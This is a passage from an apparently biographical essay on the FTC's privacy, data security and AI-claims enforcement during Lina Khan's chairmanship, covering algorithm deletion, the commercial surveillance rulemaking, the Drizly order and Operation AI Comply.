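Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine raised a better objection. The FTC had not alleged that Kurbo trained any algorithm on the children's data, and nobody had identified a model for the companies to destroy. In the Everalbum case, by contrast, facial recognition was central. However, Slaughter and colleagues cite court decisions that let the FTC's orders reach beyond the exact conduct it proved, as long as the relief reasonably fits the violation. There is also a practical argument for a broad clause, since a company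 knows much better than the agency what it has built. The drawback is that outsiders cannot tell whether WW and Kurbo had anything to destroy, so the case, though important as a precedent, is little evidence of how well algorithm deletion works.

Pham was at the FTC when it announced the settlement, but the commissioners had probably voted on the case before she arrived. The FTC recorded the vote as 5–0. Chopra left the Commission in October 2021, and his seat stayed empty until May 2022, so the fifth vote was most likely his. The agency kept using the remedy after 2022, including in its 2023 case against Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company.

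### The commercial surveillance rulemaking

WW and Kurbo paid a penalty for violating the children's privacy rules, but Everalbum, which violated Section 5 by deceiving its users, paid nothing. Chopra explained that the FTC could not seek penalties for a first offence of that kind because it had never turned its past decisions on data into a formal rule, as Section 18 of the FTC Act allows.

In August 2022 the Commission took the first step towards such rules, by a 3–2 vote. Its notice concerned weak data security and "commercial surveillance", which the FTC defined as "collecting, analyzing, and profiting from information about people". The notice asked the public how common harmful practices were and whether the agency should regulate how companies collect, use, keep, share and sell consumer data, but it contained no draft rule. People had 60 days to comment, and the FTC held an online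 forum on 8 September. The Congressional Research Service wrote that the result would be the agency's first wholly new rule of this type in decades.

Phillips and Wilson both voted against the notice. Phillips argued that the FTC was recasting itself "as a legislature", according to the lawyers Millar and Marshall. He also said that its definition of commercial surveillance "captures any collection or use of consumer data", as Zweifel-Keegan reported. The definition is broad enough to cover a bakery that studies its regulars' orders to decide how much bread to make. Such breadth is less harmful in a list of questions than in a binding rule, but companies could not tell from the notice which practices the FTC wanted to stop.

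Wilson's main concern was that the rulemaking had the "potential to derail" the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Publishes an Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. A House committee had approved the bill in July, and it would have been the first comprehensive federal privacy law. Khan replied that if Congress passed a law, the Commission would reconsider whether it needed rules. Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the other Democrat in the majority, supported action by both Congress and the Commission, according to Mondaq's *The Federal Trade Commission Intent on Regulating Commercial Surveillance*.

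The full House never voted on the bill, and Khan's term as chair ended in January 2025 without a proposed rule, so the agency still had to deal with most data practices one company at a time. In her last days as chair, the FTC published early findings on "surveillance pricing", in which retailers use personal information such as a shopper's location or browsing history to set individual prices, and asked the public for comments. Ferguson closed the comment period less than a week later, according to Retail Brew's *New FTC chair shuts down public comment on retailers’ surveillance pricing* (2025).

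### Data security and the technologist team

Sources credit the FTC's technologists with more specific work on data security than on the other policies of these years. In her FTC post announcing the Office of Technology, Nguyen listed two articles that her team had published while Pham was at the agency. On 4 January 2022 the team warned companies to fix a flaw in Log4j, free software that many programs use to record events. The flaw let an attacker take control of a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text. On 20 May the team published an article on telling people about data breaches, arguing that a company that stays silent may violate Section 5 even where no specific law requires a notice, for instance if the delay stops customers from protecting themselves.

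Nguyen also wrote that the team was helping the agency design stronger security requirements for its orders, and cited the case against Drizly, an online alcohol delivery service. The FTC announced its action against the company and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, in October 2022, over security failures that exposed the data of 2.5 million consumers. It finalized the order in January 2023.

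The order required Drizly to use login protection that resists phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up a password. Many companies add a second step, such as a code sent by text message, but an employee can be tricked into typing that code into a fake website too. A physical security key checks the website's address and will not respond to an imitation. An order that required only "reasonable security" would let the company choose either method. Drizly also had to publish a schedule for deleting data and follow it. Deleting data prevents it from leaking later, and publishing the schedule lets customers hold the company to it.

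Part of the order required Rellas personally to set up a security programme at certain companies if he ran them in future. Wilson supported the case against Drizly but objected to including Rellas.

No source names Pham in connection with any of this work. Nguyen used "we" and "our team" when writing about the articles and the security requirements, and Alex Gaynor was the only technologist whose own writing on security she cited. Khan named Michael Atleson as the main author of the 2022 report to Congress and mentioned the agency's technologists only as a group. The FTC's announcement of the Kurbo settlement lists two staff contacts, both from the Bureau of Consumer Protection. Pham was a senior member of a small team when the Log4j and breach articles came out, so she may well have contributed to them. Her involvement in the Drizly case is less certain, because the FTC announced the case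 a month after the last date on which a source places her at the agency.

### AI claims

Section 5's ban on deception applies to claims about AI as it does to claims about other products. ANA (2025), an outline of advertising law from the Association of National Advertisers, traces the test for deception to a policy statement that the FTC attached to a 1984 decision. A company must also have evidence for a factual claim at the time it makes the claim.

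Exaggeration alone is not always illegal. If a company calls its hiring software "revolutionary", customers can recognise the boast, and the claim is too vague to test. If it says that the candidates its AI selects perform 30% better than others, it needs to have compared the two groups. If the comparison found no difference, the claim would be false. If the company never made a comparison, the claim would be deceptive even if it later turned out to be right, because customers would reasonably assume that the company had evidence for the figure. Slaughter and colleagues used hiring software as an example in 2021, and in February 2023 Nguyen said the new Office of Technology could check AI products for "snake oil".

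The FTC's main group of cases came after Pham had left. In September 2024 it announced five together as Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000, and the Commission made the order final in February 2025, when Ferguson was chair. That April the FTC announced a settlement with Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado had advertised 98% accuracy, but independent testing had found that the tool was 53% accurate on general text, only slightly better than guessing would be if half the texts were AI-written.

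In December 2025 the Commission cited the Trump administration's AI policy in setting aside its order against Rytr, the AI writing tool whose settlement Ferguson had opposed. Rytr could produce detailed customer reviews from very little information, and the FTC had included it in Operation AI Comply because buyers could use it to post fake ones. The complaint did not accuse Rytr of exaggerating what its AI could do. Ferguson's FTC was thus willing to punish false claims about AI, but rejected the idea that selling a general writing tool is unfair because some customers might misuse it.
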